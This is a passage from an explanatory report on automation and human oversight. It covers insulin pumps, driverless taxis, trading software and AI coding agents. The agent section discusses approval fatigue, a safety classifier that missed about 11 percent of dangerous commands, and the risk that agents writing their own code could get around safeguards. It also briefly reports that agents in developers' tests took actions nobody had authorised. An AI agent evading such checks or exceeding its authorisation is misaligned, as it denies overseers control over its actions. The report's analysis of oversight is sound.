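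The trials show a large benefit from automating the rest. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary pump, hybrid systems raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range (3.9 to 10 mmol/l) by 19.7 percentage points, or almost five hours a day, and more advanced hybrids raised it by 24.1 points. The effect on dangerously low glucose was very uncertain, and there were signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

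The same analysis ranked fully automated systems first, with a gain of 25.5 points. But only one of the 46 trials tested such a system, and the uncertainty range ran from 11 to 40 points, so this is weak evidence that full automation beats a hybrid. Trials that changed only what the user had to do provide better evidence.

| Trial | Participants | What users stopped doing | Time in range with less input | Time in range with full input | Estimated difference |
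|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH | 46 people aged 12 to 20 | Counting carbohydrates (they chose a preset meal size instead) | 69.9% | 70.7% | −0.6 points (95% interval −2.4 to 1.1) |
| CLOSE-IT | Adults aged 18 to 70 | Reporting meals at all | 66% | 69% | −2.2 points (−6.2 to 1.7) |

The first row comes from *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, which suggests that a rough meal size is about as useful as a careful count. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report the preliminary results in the second row in *Fully closed-loop systems*. Not reporting meals added an estimated half an hour or so a day outside the target range, though the data are compatible with an hour and a half. CLOSE-IT also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets and used open-source software developed by people with diabetes. In January 2026 no manufacturer had clearance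 to sell a system that worked without meal reports.

Half an hour a day may be an acceptable trade-off for someone who often forgets to report meals. In the trials, people in the comparison group reported their meals, but Lal and colleagues note that many users, especially young ones, struggle to do this consistently. A teenager who reports only half his meals might do better with a system that doesn't rely on meal reports.

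Full automation may also suit some people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom still make some insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found that time in range rose by about 22 percentage points. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis spent 52.8 percent of the time in range with a fully automated system, compared with 37.7 percent on their usual treatment. The only severe episode of low glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

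A user who doesn't report meals still has to replace sensors, notice a blocked tube and, with current systems, report exercise. How much more the pump can do alone depends mainly on how fast insulin works. A faster insulin would make meal reports less useful, even if the software stayed the same.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi controls its steering, brakes and speed with nobody at the wheel, but only in places and conditions its operator has chosen. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, maps each service area in detail before its cars carry passengers there, and it can suspend the service in bad weather. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* that the standard levels of driving automation depend on how bounded the environment is, who drives and who takes over when something fails. A driverless taxi has to handle its own failures, usually by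 pulling over or stopping.

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, perhaps because roadworks have closed a lane, it sends camera views and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant can answer or suggest a path, but the software decides whether to follow the suggestion. This reverses the roles in decision support, where software advises and a person decides.

Delay is a good reason not to let the remote assistant steer. Reaction time and the radio link could easily take 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 10 metres. The delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for an answer.

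Having a car wait for help works only if the human assistants can keep up with requests. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm this. The company said a surge of requests caused delays, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. A small team can look after a large fleet only while the cars need help at different times. The IMO's code for autonomous ships covers the same problem when one control centre supervises several vessels.

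Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Moving out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, but a person at the wheel would probably have checked where the pedestrian was.

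#### How the crash record compares with human drivers

Judging whether driverless taxis are safer than people requires comparing crash rates, because individual accidents can't show it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered driving with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85 percent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent interval of 39 to 99 percent. Its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96 percent lower.

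These differences are too large to dismiss, but the study has several limits:

- Waymo's own employees carried it out.
- Companies must report even minor crashes by driverless cars, while many human crashes never reach the police. The researchers had to estimate how many were missing.
- The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
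- The results cover ordinary streets in four cities and may not apply to motorways or snow.
- The distance was too short to compare deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one.

An average can also hide a specific weakness. In late 2025 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Waymo because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin counted 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December, which meant updating the software again. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can recur across a city, though a successful update corrects every car.

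A driverless car has no driver to fine for a traffic offence, so a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice of the violation to the company.

Driverless taxis can act alone because their operators restrict where they drive, stopping is usually safe, and regulators can count the crashes. The driving itself is fast physical control, but people still decide how safe the cars must be and which streets they may use, which are political questions.

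### Algorithmic trading

Some economic decisions can be left to software. In trading, programs now place most orders on the largest share markets, and no one approves them individually.

Trading programs act alone because a slow trader loses money. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose its program is offering 10,000 shares at $50.00 when news raises their value to $50.05. The market maker loses $500 if a rival's program buys the shares before its own program withdraws the offer.

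Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such opportunities last. They studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, traders could make a nearly certain profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person who takes half a second to react will miss such a trade, so *W* in the earlier comparison of costs is the trade's whole value.

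The need for speed in trading comes from rules that people wrote, unlike the signal delay to Mars. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a trader whose order arrives a microsecond earlier gets the trade. Budish and colleagues propose matching orders in auctions held at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Programs would still do the trading, but tiny differences in speed would matter much less. When speed is the argument for autonomy, it is worth asking whether a rule change could remove the need for speed.

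#### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician missed one server. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated this function, so when the market opened, the flag activated the function there.

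The old function sent out small orders until they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked the total, and nobody had checked whether the old function still worked. It could no longer detect when an order was complete, and it responded to 212 customer orders with more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Human oversight failed at several points. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm's tool for monitoring positions relied on a person to notice a problem. While the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

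An automatic limit would probably have kept the loss small. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion. It survived only with emergency funding from investors, and a rival took it over the following year.

#### Order limits and circuit breakers

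The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block any that exceed a credit limit or have an obviously wrong price or size. People set the limits in advance, and software applies them to each order in well under a millisecond. These checks take the place of a person's approval, much as run-time assurance does in an aircraft.

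A firm's limits can't stop a crash that arises from many firms trading at once, so exchanges also use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price movement. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 share index normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Separate limits pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes.

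A pause gives people time to find out what is happening and get back into the loop. Even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Trading in an important futures contract was halted for five seconds, which was long enough for some traders to return with new orders, and the contract's price began to recover just after the halt.

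Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse, because traders may rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5 percent and ended it for the day after 7 percent. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then withdrew it. The two limits were close together, so after the pause traders had good reason to expect that trading would end for the day.

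A person does not need to approve each trade, mainly because the trading firm can measure its losses in money, cap them in advance and bear most of them itself. Benefit decisions also involve money, but the claimant bears the loss when an agency wrongly stops a payment, so the agency has less reason than a trading firm to strictly limit the damage its software can do.

### Software agents and approval fatigue

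AI agents can search files, run commands and send messages to complete a task. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of them. OpenAI's definition emphasises independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises that a language model directs its own process and tool use.

Many agents ask the user's permission before each step that could matter, which puts the user in the loop. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this often fails because users must supervise the agent while doing their own work. To judge a request properly, a user needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next command will change. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its stated plan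 or assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests.

They use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" for both the loss of attention, or approval fatigue, and the slower loss of skill. They reject the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions.

The claim about attention has better support than the claim about lost skill, which rests mostly on users' own accounts and on research into other kinds of AI. The colonoscopy studies described earlier disagree about whether doctors lose skill at all.

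Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 percent of its permission requests. Most were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It compared their responses with those of a classifier, a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

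| | Blocked | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Adding a person's approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

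This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but weaker evidence about how well professionals protect their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. The comparison leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

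Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The classifier resembles the safety check on Perseverance's paths, but given an accurate map, the rover's check can err only by rejecting safe paths, while the classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

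People may also think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste or direction, not danger. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend showing users a finished block of work to review at once, saving their attention for decisions that need judgement, and letting software check the rest. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

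Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

#### Full autonomy or graded autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that some agents should not be built. It sorts agents into five levels by how much the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths a programmer has written; at the third, it chooses which tools to use; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance.

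They compare the benefits and risks at each level for values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. Risks to safety, security and privacy increase with each level, because errors can compound and an agent that writes its own code might get around a safeguard. They find no clear benefit that only the highest level provides, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. In 2026 several AI developers reported that agents in their own tests had taken actions nobody had authorised.

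One example is a false warning in 1980 of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, which people exposed by comparing separate warning systems. This supports having independent evidence and time to examine it more than it supports human approval as such, because an officer with a single faulty screen might have believed the warning.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue for choosing the degree of autonomy to suit the task. In their view, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended. They define five levels by the user's role and apply them to a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The last two rows of the table below extend their example.

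| User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summaries while the user does the research |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the tasks with the user |
| Consultant | Does most of the work and asks the user about sources and direction |
| Approver | Works alone, but asks before certain risky steps, such as paying for data |
| Observer | Works alone while the user can only watch |

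Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator might safely run all day without supervision, while one with access to a bank account might need approval for each payment. They suggest that an independent body could certify how autonomously an agent behaves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

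The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Neither would forbid the calculator agent, because it can't write code beyond its limits even though it runs without supervision. The first position rejects any agent with broad powers and no effective human control, while the second requires a justification for it. The case against such an agent seems strong while nobody can reliably predict what it will do. But banning it would not make the lower levels of autonomy safe, because approval fatigue undermines the approver's role.

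It is also hard to tell from the outside which level of autonomy an agent has. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications by reading their code to see what each could do and how people could oversee it. Seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning that at least part of the system never consulted the user. The researchers note that an application may involve a person at one point while other agents within it work unseen.

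#### Where programmers want to keep control

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI in their work and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after removing incomplete, careless or uninformative ones. Three language models placed the 1,535 answers in these responses on a five-level scale, with the level for each decided by majority vote. Two researchers checked the answers from a sample of 67 participants and closely agreed with the models.

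The median answer was the third level, where AI produces the work but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. The median was one level lower for design and planning, and for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. That level is decision support, where AI makes suggestions but developers do the work and make the decisions themselves. Developers were most willing to hand over testing and other quality checks. Across all tasks, developers would let AI decide without required approval in 26 percent of answers.

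These developers' work was all digital, and they divided it by how much judgement and personal contact it involved. The more a developer identified with a task, the less autonomy she would give the AI, even if she thought it could do the job. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all.

The study measured developers' preferences, so it can't show which division of work produces the best software. It covered only one company, which strongly promotes AI, and people with firm opinions may have been more likely to reply. Preference alone may be a poor guide, because developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions on mentally demanding tasks, where a wrong decision may be hardest to notice.
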